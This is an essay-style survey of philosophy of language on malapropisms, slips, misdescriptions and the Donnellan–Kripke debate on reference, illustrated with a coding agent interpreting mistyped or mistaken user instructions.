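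Lepore and Ludwig doubt that much disagreement remains between Dummett and Davidson. They hold that someone competent in a public language is ready to interpret any speaker, by default, as an ideal user of it. On this view, Dummett's common language plays a large role in how people understand each other, and people make the adjustments Davidson describes when the default fails.

### Is Davidson's position consistent?

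Ernie Lepore and Matthew Stone argued in 2017 that Davidson's own commitments require the conventions he wanted to do without. Suppose a dinner guest admires a fancy bowl and calls it a "soup latrine". The other guests can tell from the circumstances that she means some vessel for liquid, but not whether she means a bowl, an urn or a tureen. They arrive at "tureen" only by supposing that she was trying to say a similar-sounding word and giving that word its conventional meaning. According to Lepore and Stone, the malapropism therefore gets its meaning from a shared vocabulary that the speaker was trying to use.

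Davidson can accept most of this. What he called a prior theory includes the established vocabulary that speakers bring to a conversation, but he denied that it has to be the community's vocabulary. Suppose the guest was aiming at the word "tartine", which means an open sandwich, but has always used it for tureens. Hearers who worked out the intended word and gave it its usual meaning would think she was talking about a soup sandwich. To understand her, they need to know what she uses "tartine" for. The word's conventional meaning is normally the best evidence of that, but here it would mislead them.

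Lepore and Stone also appeal to a view Davidson accepted, externalism, which holds that what a word means depends partly on things outside the speaker's head. Their example is "bromance", which Dave Carnie coined in the 1990s for a close friendship between men. Carnie didn't know everything about the kind of friendship he had named, and other people went on to argue about which friendships counted. Lepore and Stone conclude that it took a community to give the word a definite meaning. But those people could argue about extending the word only because Carnie had already used it for something. Someone can coin a word without knowing everything about what it names, just as parents can name a baby without knowing her blood type or future career. Davidson's externalism requires the speaker to have dealt with the right things in the world, which is possible without a convention for talking about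 them.

Elisabeth Camp (2016) also charges Davidson with inconsistency. Davidson was a holist, who thought that a word gets its meaning from its connections with many other words and sentences. Camp objects that a passing theory, made for one occasion, is too small to supply those connections. One can answer that the speaker's prior theory already contains them, so Mrs Malaprop did not have to create them on the spot.

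So Davidson's position seems consistent, but a successful conversation may not show that it is true. Hearers often understand what a speaker is trying to say before they have any view about the words. A host who hears "Could you pass the soup latrine?" can reach for the tureen and puzzle over "latrine" afterwards, if at all. The host can fairly claim to know what the guest meant, but hearing her use "latrine" in other sentences would give better evidence of whether the word had a new meaning when she used it. Malapropisms are therefore clearer evidence that speakers can make themselves understood with the wrong words than that those words have changed their meaning.

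### Malapropisms as mispronunciations

Unnsteinsson defends intentionalism differently. He accepts the principle that nobody says anything without meaning it, though malapropisms look like counterexamples. When Kerry said "wasabi" for "Wahhabi", he seems to have said something about the condiment without meaning anything about it. Unnsteinsson answers that Kerry mispronounced "Wahhabi". On his view, what a speaker says depends on the speaker's communicative intention, which has to fit the linguistic meaning of the word the speaker was aiming at but doesn't have to fit the word that came out.

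Ordinary mispronunciation makes this seem less strange. The "t" in "toe" differs acoustically from the "t" in "tea" because speakers are already shaping their lips for the next vowel, but hearers take both for the same sound. They compensate for much of the variation in speech without noticing it. Unnsteinsson suspects that philosophers have focused on the errors hearers notice, especially those that happen to produce another word.

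He then offers two arguments against the conventionalist. The first is that conventional meaning leaves too much open to determine what somebody said. Suppose Kerry's sentence was "Wasabi is a dangerous sect". "Wasabi" can refer to the condiment or to the plant it comes from, and a conventionalist has to say which of them Kerry was talking about. A speech about a religious movement gives no reason to choose either. Kerry may have had the condiment more readily in mind, but a conventionalist who appeals to that is relying on the speaker's state of mind. Otherwise, the conventionalist has to say that what Kerry said was indeterminate between the two. The same trouble arises if somebody who means to say "Take those dead bats to the tank" says "bank" instead, which could mean the side of a river or a place that keeps money.

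A conventionalist might accept the indeterminacy, since it is unsurprising that a garbled sentence has no definite content. Unnsteinsson replies that in ordinary contexts the conventions require hearers to take "bank" in one sense or the other. He adds that if the slip has no definite sense, what the speaker said cannot be true or false, unlike the things people ordinarily say. This point weakens the original counterexample, because Kerry would not have said anything definite about wasabi without meaning it. The point is weaker against a conventionalist who claims only that the words kept their usual range of meanings.

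The second argument is that conventionalists draw an arbitrary line between errors. When Osama bin Laden was killed, many media outlets reported that "Obama" had been killed. "Osama" and "Obama" have the same number of syllables and the same stress, and speakers may have produced the "b" of "bin Laden" too early. If a newsreader had said "Ofama", nobody would claim that they had said anything about anyone. Yet the same sort of process could have produced either error. Unnsteinsson asks why one should count as saying that the president was dead and the other as saying nothing.

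Speech errors tend to produce real words rather than meaningless strings, which psychologists call the lexical bias effect. A speaker who knows the name "Aubrey" and stumbles over "Audrey" is more likely to say "Aubrey" than "Aukrey". Unnsteinsson attributes the effect mostly to similarities of form, such as stress and grammatical role. He sees no reason to treat the wrong word's meaning as what the speaker said if that meaning does little to explain why the word came out.

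The conventionalist can answer that similar causes may have different results. Suppose two callers each get one digit wrong, and one reaches a stranger while the other reaches a dead line. They made the same kind of slip, but it isn't arbitrary to say that only one of them rang a stranger. Likewise, an audience could take away false news about the president from "Obama" but not from "Ofama". This comparison supports the conventionalist only if saying something is more like reaching a number than like trying to reach one, which is what the two sides disagree about.

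Unnsteinsson's theory also has awkward consequences. Canon Spooner, after whom spoonerisms are named, is supposed to have left the pulpit, turned back and announced, "When in my sermon I said 'Aristotle' I meant St. Paul." The philosopher Michael Devitt thinks it natural to say that Spooner had St. Paul in mind but referred to Aristotle. Devitt also suggested to Unnsteinsson that when the meaning of the wrong word helps to cause an error, one could attribute that meaning to the speaker. Unnsteinsson answers that the cause of an utterance is distinct from its content, and maintains that Spooner pronounced "St. Paul" as "Aristotle". He admits that it seems absurd to say the same of a person who says "Joanne" for "Frank", but regards such cases as rare anomalies that the theory should not be based on.

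Mistaken words look less anomalous if one asks how the error arose. Stojnic argues that which word a person has uttered depends on the process that produced the speech and on how the speaker acquired the word, not on the speaker's intention or the closeness of the pronunciation. This allows for two kinds of slip, in which a speaker either selects the right word and garbles its sounds or selects the wrong word and pronounces it correctly. "Vine" for "wine" from an Icelandic speaker is plausibly the first kind, and "Aristotle" for "St. Paul" the second. Unnsteinsson's theory is convincing for the first kind, but for the second it stretches the idea of pronunciation a long way.

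### Overhearing and shared vocabulary

Another objection concerns eavesdroppers, who cannot ask speakers what they mean. In *Overhearing uninterpreted sounds*, Lazurca imagines Jane eavesdropping on Jack and Jill, who are on a walk. Jill mentions that John did not invite her to his party, and Jack calls this "very auspicious". She replies that she had found it "pretty ambitious". Both mean "suspicious", and each works out what the other means.

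Jack chooses his words for Jill and has no expectations about how Jane will interpret them. Lazurca sees this as a difficulty for Davidson, but gives more weight to a second, which is that Jane doesn't know what either speaker's word means. Jack knows what he means by "auspicious", so once he sees that Jill uses "ambitious" in the same way, he knows what she means too. Jill can reason the same way from her own word. Jane can discover that the two words match, but she learns nothing from the match unless she already knows what one of them means. The Rosetta Stone helped scholars read hieroglyphs because they could already read another of its inscriptions.

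Lazurca concludes that to understand a conversation, a person must either take part in it or already know what all but one of the participants mean by their words. An eavesdropper therefore needs a prior theory that fits at least one speaker's usage. Davidson had said that communication does not require such a theory. Lazurca thinks readers are ordinarily in the eavesdropper's position, as they cannot question the author of an old inscription or of a letter addressed to somebody else.

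In real life Jane would have little trouble, because Jack goes on to explain in ordinary English that he had thought John and Jill were good friends. Lazurca treats this explanation as a convenience of the example, since Davidson's model is supposed to work even for people who share no words. But in that extreme case the conclusion seems too strong, because Jane could also observe when Jack calls things auspicious. If he does so whenever somebody appears to be hiding something, she has evidence of what the word means and not just of what it matches. Lepore and Ludwig point out that linguists do work out unfamiliar languages by finding such regularities. That takes long observation, however, and a person with only one overheard conversation or one short note has to rely on a shared vocabulary to understand most of it.

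Coding agents are often in Jane's position. Developers leave notes for each other in a project, and an agent may read them long after the developers have moved on. If two developers privately used "authorization" to mean checking passwords, the agent can discover this only from the code and the rest of what they wrote, and only if they used most of their other words in the usual way.

This suggests a position between the two camps. *Temperate Semantic Conventionalism* accepts that there is a good case that conventions are not enough for communication, but rejects Davidson's argument that they are generally unnecessary. That argument starts from radical interpretation, in which someone interprets a speaker without any prior knowledge of the language.

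Others keep conventions by allowing them to be very short-lived. David Lewis defined a convention, roughly, as a regularity that nearly everyone in a group follows and expects others to follow, and that people prefer to follow provided that the others do. There must also be an alternative that could have served instead, as with driving on the left or the right. Lepore and Ludwig drop the requirement of a past regularity, because nations can agree on rules for treating prisoners in a war that never comes. On their view, a speaker and hearer who settle on an interpretation share a convention, even if it lasts for one sentence. *The problem of lexical innovation* (Armstrong 2016) also defends a dynamic view in reply to Davidson.

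Lepore and Ludwig say that their change does not seriously damage Davidson's position, since he can restate his claim as one about conventions that people share beforehand. Their account fits Goodman Ace better than Mrs Malaprop, because Ace expects his listeners to adjust. Mrs Malaprop does not know that her listeners have adjusted, so it is hard to see her as party to an arrangement with them.

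### Two mistyped file names

The first two instructions to the coding agent clearly distinguish the camps, because both contain slips but only one slip produces a real name.

| | "Fix the bug in utlis.py" | "Delete report_2024.csv" |
|---|---|---|
| What the user meant, on either view | Fix the bug in utils.py | Delete report_2025.csv |
| What the user said, for a conventionalist | Nothing complete, since no file has that name | Delete report_2024.csv |
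| What the user said, for Unnsteinsson | Fix the bug in utils.py | Delete report_2025.csv |

The conventionalist has to say that a user who types "utlis.py" has given an incomplete instruction, which the agent then completes. This description is a little awkward, but it still allows the agent to fix the right file.

Unnsteinsson's argument from "wasabi" does not apply to "report_2024.csv". "Wasabi" has two meanings, but only one file in the project has the name the user typed, so the conventional reading is unambiguous. It would be ambiguous only if two folders each held a report_2024.csv.

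The charge of arbitrariness does apply. On a standard English keyboard the user's finger could as easily have landed on the letter "r", just below the 4 and the 5, and typed "report_202r.csv", which doesn't exist. The conventionalist must say that the user instructed the agent to delete a report by hitting one wrong key, but would have given no complete instruction by hitting another a centimetre away. The slip produced a real name because people often name files in a series, which puts many real names one keystroke apart. Lexical bias cannot explain it, since the position of the keys has nothing to do with which files exist. But the comparison with the telephone fits this case well too, because a wrong digit that produces the name of a real file can get that file deleted.

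Davidson's account handles these slips less well than it handles Mrs Malaprop's mistakes, because first meaning depends on how the speaker intends the words to be interpreted. Mrs Malaprop intends her hearers to interpret "epitaphs" in a certain way, but the user doesn't know that "2024" is on the screen and so has no intention about how it should be interpreted. Unnsteinsson avoids this problem by tying the intention to the name the user meant to type. But his theory has trouble with "Add authorization", where the user typed the word they meant to type. Intentionalists may need both accounts, one for slips and one for false beliefs about words.

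### What depends on the answer

Suppose the agent deletes report_2024.csv. A conventionalist will say that it did what the user said, though not what the user meant. Unnsteinsson would have to say that it did neither. Both agree that the agent deleted the wrong file. They also agree about all the evidence it had beforehand, including the name as typed and anything else in the conversation, so neither theory would have helped it notice the slip.

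The answer affects whether the agent can truthfully say "I did what you said" after the deletion. It can on the conventionalist view but not on Unnsteinsson's. On either view, though, this is a poor excuse if the user had written a few messages earlier that the 2025 report was out of date and would have to be deleted. Without such a clue, the agent has a good excuse on either view, because people normally type the names they intend.

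The dispute matters more to somebody writing rules for an agent. The rule "Delete only the files that the user has said to delete" permits the deletion of report_2024.csv if the conventionalist is right, but forbids it if Unnsteinsson is right. A rule can avoid this ambiguity by referring to either "the file name as typed" or "the file the user intends", although an agent can check the typed name directly and has to infer the intention. A log entry stating that the user typed "Delete report_2024.csv" is also accurate under either theory, and anyone who later has to work out what went wrong will need the exact characters.

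## Misdescription: referring to a thing by a false description

Slips and malapropisms put a wrong word into a sentence, whereas a misdescription uses the intended words to say something false about a thing. For example, a user might write "Delete load_legacy, the unused function" when another part of the program calls that function. Correcting the words would not help, since the user chose and typed them as planned. An agent has to work out why the user included the description, because the same false description may not matter to one request but may remove the reason for another.

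### Two uses of a description

A definite description is a phrase such as "the tallest tree" or "Smith's murderer" that should fit exactly one thing. Bertrand Russell held that when nothing fits the description, the statement is false. P. F. Strawson held that it is neither true nor false, because the speaker has failed to refer to anything. Donnellan (1966), in *Reference and Definite Descriptions*, replied that both had overlooked a difference in how people use descriptions.

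Suppose someone finds the body of Smith, a lovable man, sees how brutally he died, and says, "Smith's murderer is insane." They don't know who did it, and the remark is about whoever did. Donnellan called this the attributive use. Later, Jones is on trial for the murder and behaves oddly in the dock. An observer says the same sentence, meaning Jones. This is the referential use, in which the speaker uses the description to get the audience to think of a particular person. "Jones" or "the man in the dock" would have worked as well.

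The difference becomes clear if Smith in fact killed himself. The person who found the body has called nobody insane, because there was no murderer. The observer in court has still called Jones insane, and Donnellan thought that if Jones complained, the observer couldn't defend the remark by saying that Jones hadn't killed anyone. Even a listener who believed all along that Jones was innocent could have understood whom the observer meant.

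Whether a description is used referentially depends on what the speaker intends it to do, and the reasons a speaker gives are good evidence of that intention. Believing that a certain person fits the description is neither sufficient nor necessary, as Donnellan's examples show. Someone at Jones's trial for Smith's murder may be sure that Jones is guilty, yet defend the remark "Smith's murderer is insane" by arguing that anyone who killed in that way must be insane. That use is attributive, and if the real murderer turns out to be somebody else, the speaker is right as long as that person is insane. A visitor who considers the man on the throne a usurper can still refer to him by asking the man's followers, "Is the king in his countinghouse?"

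### The book on the table

Donnellan extended the distinction to orders with the example "Bring me the book on the table". Suppose there is no book on the table, but one beside it. If the speaker used the description referentially, the hearer can fetch that book and ask whether it is the one the speaker meant. It may well be, in which case the hearer has fulfilled the order.

Suppose someone has told the speaker that a book is lying on a prized antique table, where nobody should put anything. The speaker gives the same order, this time attributively. If the report was false, nobody can obey the order. Bringing the book from the floor would not count, because the speaker had no particular book in mind and wanted whatever book was on that table.

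According to *Reference Identification and Reference Identification Failures* (Goodman, 1986), early computer programs for understanding language turned a description into a pattern and accepted an object only if it matched in every respect. People are more flexible, as Goodman showed with recorded instructions for assembling a toy water pump. An expert on the telephone told an apprentice to "stick the little hole over the teeth", although the piece had two holes. The apprentice started, backed off, looked at the piece again and then attached it correctly. Goodman proposed a model called "Find What I Mean" that would let a program recover from faulty descriptions in a similar way.

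The same apprentice later misunderstood an unclear description and put a valve into the wrong opening, but didn't notice because it fitted. The expert added that the valve should fit loosely, which made the mistake even harder to detect. An agent is in much the same position when it deletes the wrong file because a mistyped name matches one that exists.

### When there is nothing to refer to

Donnellan did not think that reference always succeeds. He imagined seeing what looks like a man in the distance and asking, "Is the man carrying a walking stick the professor of history?" He then distinguished four cases:

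| What is really there | Has the speaker referred to anything? | Does the question have an answer? |
|---|---|---|
| A man with a walking stick | Yes, the man | Yes |
| A man with an umbrella | Yes, the man | Yes, though the hearer may also point out the umbrella |
| A rock that looks like a man | Yes, the rock | Probably no straightforward one |
| Nothing but a trick of the light | Perhaps not | No |

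In the case of the rock, simply answering "No, that is not the professor of history" would mislead, because it suggests that the thing is some other person. Donnellan attributed this to what the speaker referred to, since the question makes no sense when asked of a rock. Reference fails, if at all, only when the speaker could not point to anything afterwards and say, "That is what I meant," which takes much more than a false description.

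The same four cases arise with instructions. Suppose a user asks an agent to "add a test for the short function in loader.py". The function may be short, or it may be two hundred lines long, and the agent can write the test either way. In the third case, the user has mistaken a block of disabled code for a function. The agent can find the code the user meant, but that code never runs, so there is nothing to test. In the fourth case, the user is remembering a function from a different project, so the agent has nothing to find.

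The instruction about load_legacy resembles the case of the umbrella. The function exists and the agent can find it, but the description is false.

### No single corrected wording

Strawson noticed that we sometimes credit people with saying something true despite a faulty description. His example was "The United States Chamber of Deputies contains representatives of two major parties". No body has that title, but most people would let the remark pass. Strawson explained that we amend the statement to fit what we guess the speaker intended, and then judge the amended statement.

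In a footnote, Donnellan asked what the amended statement would be. It could use "the United States Congress", but a speaker who is misinformed about the title might reject those words, and certainly did not mean to say them. Any other description that picks out the right body, such as "the lower house of the United States Congress", would serve equally well, so there is no one amended statement to judge. We don't need one either, because to amend the statement we must already know what the speaker was referring to, and then we can ask whether that body has representatives of two parties.

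Donnellan set slips of the tongue aside in this argument, and typing errors show why. The user who typed "utlis.py" meant to type "utils.py", so the instruction has exactly one correct repair, and the user would recognize it at once. The instruction about load_legacy has many possible repairs:

- "Delete load_legacy, the function on line 40."
- "Delete load_legacy, the function that reads the old file format."
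- "Delete load_legacy, the function that the rest of the program relies on."

All three could be true of the function, but the user did not mean to type any of them. The third would be odd to write, because it gives a reason against the deletion. To correct a misdescription, the agent therefore has to correct a belief and then ask whether the request still stands, rather than just find the right words.

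### What the speaker refers to and what the words refer to

Saul Kripke accepted Donnellan's examples but explained them differently in *Speaker's Reference and Semantic Reference* (1977). He began from Grice's distinction between conventional meaning and speaker's meaning. The lecture notes *Kripke on Donnellan* illustrate this distinction with a speaker who says that the police are around the corner and means "let's split!"

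Kripke drew a parallel distinction for reference. The semantic referent of an expression is the thing it picks out under the conventions of the language. The speaker's referent is the thing the speaker wants to talk about and believes to be the semantic referent. In the simple case, the speaker intends only to talk about whatever the words pick out, as with Donnellan's attributive use. In the complex case, the speaker separately intends to talk about a particular thing and believes the words pick it out. If that belief is false, the two referents differ.

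Names can go wrong in the same way. Two people see Smith in the distance and mistake him for Jones. One asks, "What is Jones doing?" and the other answers, "Raking the leaves." They are talking about Smith, but nobody would conclude that "Jones" is a name for Smith. Kripke thought that "Smith's murderer" likewise keeps its usual referent, even when an observer in court uses it to talk about an innocent man. He added that such mix-ups would occur even in a language in which descriptions worked exactly as Russell said, so the fact that they occur in English can't refute Russell's theory.

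*Reference in Context* (Dožudić, 2013) gives further evidence from conversation. A party guest looks as if he is drinking a martini but isn't, and you say, "The man drinking a martini is irritating." Your friend can reply, "He is not drinking a martini, but he certainly is irritating", where "he" is the guest you had in mind. But a friend who knows that another guest really is drinking a martini and is good company can reply, "No, he is not", and then explain that your guest has something else in his glass. This time "he" is the real martini drinker. If your description had referred only to the guest you had in mind, the second reply would make no sense.

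Davidson came to a similar view in his paper on malapropisms, which *The Essential Davidson* reprints. In his version of the murder story, Jones is the speaker, not the accused. Davidson says Jones "has said something true by using a sentence that is false". Jones said something true about the man he had in mind, if that man is insane, but Jones's mistake about the murder can't change what "Smith's murderer" refers to. Davidson saw nothing strange in this, since people use false sentences to say true things whenever they speak ironically or in metaphors.

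Davidson treated misdescriptions differently from malapropisms. He argued that Mrs Malaprop gives "epitaphs" a new first meaning, whereas Jones's phrase "Smith's murderer" works through the normal meanings of its words. Marino (2011), in *Reference and Misdescriptions*, notes that Donnellan agreed on this point, although Alfred MacKay had accused him of siding with Humpty Dumpty.

The contrast matters in longer requests. An agent that reads "authorization" as "authentication" must usually do so throughout the request. But suppose the user writes, "Delete load_legacy, the unused function, and then list any other unused functions", when other code does call load_legacy. The agent should still read "unused" in its ordinary sense and list only functions that nothing calls.

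Philosophers still disagree about whether a misdescription itself can refer. Michael Devitt, whose view Marino discusses, thinks descriptions have a referential meaning but the thing must fit the description. Marino thinks some false descriptions can refer, but not all. One reason to want a limit is that "the book on the table" can get the hearer to fetch a book from the floor, but would hardly get them to fetch an umbrella.

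This dispute matters less than one might expect to someone carrying out an instruction. Leth (2020), in *Speaker's Referent and Semantic Referent in Interpretive Interaction*, argues that hearers are always concerned with the speaker's referent and have no use for the semantic one. Kripke's distinction is still useful for spotting trouble. Suppose the project does contain exactly one unused function, called parse_old. If the user had written only "Delete the unused function", the words would have referred to parse_old, although the user meant load_legacy. An agent that searched for a function without callers would have found parse_old and deleted it without seeing any sign of a problem.

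The user's actual instruction also contains the name, so the name points to one function and the description to another. The agent can see the conflict but not which half is wrong. The user may have misjudged load_legacy, or may have wanted parse_old deleted and misremembered its name. Smit (2018), in *Speaker's reference, semantic reference and public reference*, adds a third notion, the public referent, which is the object that the publicly available cues indicate as the speaker's referent. An agent can't observe what the user meant, so it has to rely on such cues, for example an earlier message complaining about load_legacy.

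### Is being unused the reason?

Assume from now on that the user does mean load_legacy. Whether the agent has a good reason to delete it depends on what "unused" contributes to the request. Kronfeld (1986), in *Donnellan's Distinction and a Computational Model of Reference*, calls a description functionally relevant if it helps the hearer identify the thing, and conversationally relevant if it matters in some further way. In "The winner of this race will get $10,000", the description does more than identify a runner, because winning is the reason for the prize.

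A user who writes "the unused function" may be using "unused" only to identify the function. Suppose an agent has listed the functions in a file and wrongly marked load_legacy as the only unused one. The user replies, "Delete the unused function. Its licence doesn't let us ship it." The user has taken the label from the agent's list, and "the third function" would have identified it equally well. The licence is a reason to delete the function whether or not anything calls it. The agent should therefore delete it, although the code that calls it will need a replacement.

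Suppose instead that the user is tidying the project and wants load_legacy gone because they believe nothing needs it. If something does need it, the user has still referred to load_legacy, and the agent still knows which function that is, but the user's reason for deleting it is false.

Donnellan's two uses do not quite cover this second case. The user who is tidying the project has a particular function in mind, as in a referential use, but it matters that the function fits the description, as in an attributive one. Kronfeld argues that Donnellan's distinction combines several distinctions that can vary independently. A detective who finds fingerprints on the weapon that killed Smith says, "The man whose fingerprints these are, whoever he is, is insane." The detective does not know who the man is but is talking about the murderer, and may succeed in referring to him even if the prints belong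 to someone else. So a speaker, unlike the user, can have nobody in mind and still use a description that need not fit.

Kronfeld holds that when a conversationally relevant description fails, the whole speech act fails with it. That fits the antique table, where there is no book to bring, but it is too strong for load_legacy, which the agent can still delete. The user might even have a second reason for wanting it gone, and repeat the instruction after learning the facts. But because the deletion would succeed, the false belief is more dangerous than in Donnellan's example. Someone sent to fetch a book from an empty table finds out at once that the speaker was wrong, while an agent that simply deletes load_legacy may learn of the mistake only when the program breaks.

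### Evidence in the request

A hearer can often tell that a description does more than identify something. Kronfeld (1989), in *Conversationally Relevant Descriptions*, explains that one clue is a long phrase where a short name would do. If the mayor of New York says, "The city with the world's largest Jewish community welcomes Israel's Prime Minister", listeners assume he had a reason for not just saying "New York". The user's instruction contains the same clue. Since "load_legacy" already identifies the function, "the unused function" probably has another purpose, most likely to give the reason for the deletion.

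A second clue comes from Kronfeld's account of what such descriptions imply. Someone who says that Smith's murderer, whoever he is, is insane implies that any murderer of Smith must be insane, and would probably say the same of both murderers if there were two. Kronfeld extends this to requests with the example of a dinner guest who isn't very hungry and asks for the smallest steak, implying that it must be the smallest one because the guest wants to stay slim and polite. So an agent can ask whether the description would make sense as part of a general rule. Many programmers would accept the rule "Any unused function should go" but not "Any function on line 40 should go", so the description in "load_legacy, the function on line 40" only helps the agent to find the function.

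Neither clue is conclusive. Kronfeld quotes a newspaper article that calls Jesse Jackson "the 46-year-old Chicago clergyman", apparently just to inform readers and avoid repeating his name. A project may contain two functions called load_legacy in different files, only one of which is unused. The agent would then need the description to tell them apart, and should delete the one that fits. Or the user may have added "the unused function" to reassure the agent that the deletion is safe. In that case the user isn't deleting the function because it is unused, but the request still relies on it being unused.

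The rest of the request often settles the matter:

| Request | Probable role of "unused" | If load_legacy is in use |
|---|---|---|
| "Delete load_legacy, the unused function" | Gives the reason | The request has lost its ground |
| "Delete load_legacy, the unused function. We no longer support the old format, so fix whatever breaks" | Incidental, since the user gives another reason | The function should still go |
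| "Delete the unused function I was just editing" | Mostly identifies, though it may also give the reason | The agent knows which function, but not whether the user still wants it gone |
| "Delete any function that is unused" | Sets the condition for deletion | The request doesn't cover load_legacy |

The third request is the hardest, because one phrase may both identify the function and give the reason for deleting it. The agent needs to know whether the user would still want the function deleted after learning that the program calls it, and sometimes only the user can answer that.

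Donnellan also discussed how a hearer reports what a speaker said. If a man is kind to an unmarried woman and somebody who takes him for her husband says "Her husband is kind to her", we can report that the speaker called *him* kind. We would hesitate to call him "her husband" ourselves, because that suggests we believe he is. Likewise, if a user wrongly calls the function load_legacy unused, an agent that reports "I deleted the unused function" repeats the user's mistake. The agent can avoid this by reporting "I deleted load_legacy".

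### Why a bare filename is different

The instruction "Delete report_2024.csv" names a file without describing it. John Stuart Mill, in a passage that Dožudić quotes, observed that Dartmouth may have got its name from lying at the mouth of the river Dart, but that the town would not have to change its name if an earthquake moved the river. He wrote that names "are not dependent on the continuance of any attribute of the object". Similarly, report_2024.csv keeps its name even if somebody fills it with figures from 2025.

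The name "load_legacy" works like this too. A programmer may have chosen it when the function read only old files, and it would still be the function's name even if the function now read every file. Such names can mislead people because they look like descriptions. The user may have decided that load_legacy was unused simply because "legacy" suggests something obsolete.

A bare name can be the wrong name, but unlike a description such as "unused", it can't be false of the thing. A request that uses only a name therefore has one less source of error, but it also gives the agent less evidence of what the user believes. A user who asks an agent to delete report_2024.csv may believe that it contains only test data, but the request doesn't reveal that belief, so the agent has no claim to check against the file.

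Adding a description can make a slip easier to catch. Suppose the user means report_2025.csv but writes, "Delete report_2024.csv, the one with no totals." If the 2024 report has totals and the 2025 report doesn't, the agent has good evidence that the user typed the wrong year.

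## The Humpty Dumpty objection and the answer to it

A user can direct an agent to the function load_legacy with a description that is false of it, which raises the question of how false such a description can be. Alfred MacKay asked this in "Mr. Donnellan and Humpty Dumpty on Referring" (1968) and argued that Donnellan had no way to set a limit. Donnellan's answer has become the standard reply to the Humpty Dumpty objection.

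### MacKay's charge

MacKay thought that four things matter when somebody refers to something. Woodfield (2019), in *On Referring Referentially*, lists them:

1. the speaker's intentions;
2. the expression the speaker uses;
3. the object the speaker intends to refer to; and
4. the audience.

In Donnellan's courtroom example, an observer calls Jones "Smith's murderer" although Jones killed nobody. The observer intends to talk about Jones, who is sitting in the dock, and the audience can tell whom the observer means. Donnellan held that the observer refers to Jones even though the expression doesn't fit him. MacKay concluded that this leaves the expression with no role, because if the speaker's intention and the audience's grasp of it are enough to determine the reference, it no longer matters which words the speaker picks.

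The descriptions in Donnellan's examples nearly fit, which makes misdescription look harmless. An umbrella looks like a walking stick from a distance, and a man on trial for murder may well be a murderer. But MacKay argued that nothing in Donnellan's account requires a near fit. If a speaker can refer to something with a description that nearly fits, a speaker who has a book in mind should also be able to refer to it as "the rock on the table", and to use "the square root of 25" for something other than five. MacKay thought this was Humpty Dumpty's position, applied to reference.

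MacKay didn't deny that people understand the observer. Dožudić explains that MacKay regarded referring as only one way of letting people know what you are talking about, which is to use an expression that fits it. A wrong description may also let them know, but MacKay held that the speaker has not then referred to the thing. He saw the case as part of a larger problem, in which philosophers have to weigh the speaker's intentions against "the rather intractable independence of language" (quoted in Bianchi and Bonanini 2014, *Is there room for reference borrowing in Donnellan's historical explanation theory?*).

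Woodfield suggests a compromise: an expression refers to the intended object if it fits that object better than anything else in the context. "The man carrying a walking stick" can then refer to a man with an umbrella, as long as nobody nearby has a walking stick. "The rock on the table" can't refer to a book if there is also a rock on the table. But if somebody takes the rock away, the book may become the best fit, because it is on the table. MacKay would presumably object to that as well.

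### Donnellan's reply

Donnellan replied in the same issue of *The Philosophical Review* with "Putting Humpty Dumpty Together Again". He argued that intentions are harder to form than MacKay had assumed, because they are "essentially connected with expectations". He didn't try to say how well a description must fit.

Bianchi and Bonanini quote Donnellan's main example. If you ask people to flap their arms with the intention of flying, they can flap their arms, but normal adults in normal circumstances cannot have that intention. Similarly, anyone can say the words "It's cold here" on request. But Donnellan could not say them out of the blue to the next person who came into the room and mean that it was hot, because he would not expect that person to take "cold" in a new way.

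We can set out the argument in four steps:

1. To mean something by an utterance, a speaker must intend a hearer to understand it.
2. Nobody can intend to do what they believe to be impossible.
3. So a speaker cannot intend a hearer to understand an utterance in a way that the speaker believes the hearer has no chance of grasping.
4. So a speaker cannot mean by an utterance something that the speaker believes the hearer has no chance of grasping.

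Step 3 is the expectation constraint. Philosophers have proposed stronger and weaker versions of it, and Devitt (2020) rejects them all in *Three Mistakes About Semantic Intentions*, but the basic version in step 3 is enough to exclude Humpty Dumpty. He believes Alice has no chance of understanding "glory" as he does, so he cannot mean "a nice knock-down argument" by it, whatever he tells her afterwards.

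The same reasoning answers the objection to Grice. The Open University's *The Humpty objection* presents that objection as an argument with two premises. The first is that Humpty Dumpty is wrong to think we can mean whatever we want and choose, and the second is that Grice's theory implies that we can. It accepts the first premise but rejects the second, because Grice's theory is about intending, which differs from wanting and choosing. Someone who knows they have no government bonds may want to deposit eight million dollars' worth in their bank vault, but they cannot intend to. Grice's theory therefore explains why Humpty Dumpty is wrong. We cannot expect people to interpret us however we like, so we cannot intend them to.

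On Donnellan's reply, the speaker's choice of words also still matters. Hearers normally go by what words conventionally mean, and speakers know this, so a speaker who wants a hearer to fetch a book will normally have to say "book". Donnellan admitted that one could imagine circumstances in which somebody refers to a book as "the rock", but thought them "not so easy to come by". Such circumstances are easier to find with names. Bianchi and Bonanini imagine that you have mistaken a man raking leaves for Jones. I know that he is Smith, but I can still call him "Jones" to tell you something about him, because I know whom you will think of.

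This answers the charge that Donnellan lets a speaker refer to anything with any words, but not MacKay's claim that a speaker who uses an ill-fitting expression has only made the object known. On Donnellan's account, the words matter as evidence for the hearer, and if other evidence is good enough, the speaker can refer to something with words that don't fit it. MacKay thought the fit was part of what referring is. Dožudić finds the reply persuasive against the comparison with Humpty Dumpty, but thinks that Donnellan left MacKay's claim unanswered and that it has remained the standard complaint against him. Kripke's distinction between what speakers refer to and what their words refer to lets each side keep part of its view.

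### Why "glory" worked for Donnellan

Donnellan remarked that if he ended his reply to MacKay with "There's glory for you", he would be guilty of arrogance and probably of overrating his argument. But he didn't think anybody could accuse him of being unintelligible, because his readers would know that by "glory" he meant "a nice knockdown argument".

Humpty Dumpty and Donnellan both said "There's glory for you" and meant a knockdown argument. Unlike Alice, Donnellan's readers had the story fresh in their minds, and he knew they did. They could also see that a boast about a knockdown argument would suit the end of a reply to a critic. Davidson, in the paper on malapropisms in *The Essential Davidson*, adds that the right interpretation depends on the occasion. If Donnellan had said the same sentence before MacKay criticized him, it would have been wrong to think he was talking about an argument.

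One could instead blame Humpty Dumpty's failure on the conventions of English. Puolakka (2006), in *There's a Nice Knockdown Argument for You*, attributes this view to Noël Carroll, a philosopher of art who thinks that an author's intentions count only when the words can support them. For Noël Carroll, "glory" cannot mean "knockdown argument". Puolakka replies on Davidson's behalf that Humpty Dumpty failed because Alice had no way of understanding him, and that he might have succeeded in other circumstances.

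Donnellan's closing sentence is a good test of these explanations, because he and Humpty Dumpty spoke under the same conventions of English. If those conventions explain why Humpty Dumpty failed to communicate, Donnellan should have failed too, yet his readers understand him. A conventionalist can still say that Donnellan only conveyed something his words did not mean. Even so, the clues available to their hearers explain why Donnellan communicated and Humpty Dumpty did not, and the conventions don't.

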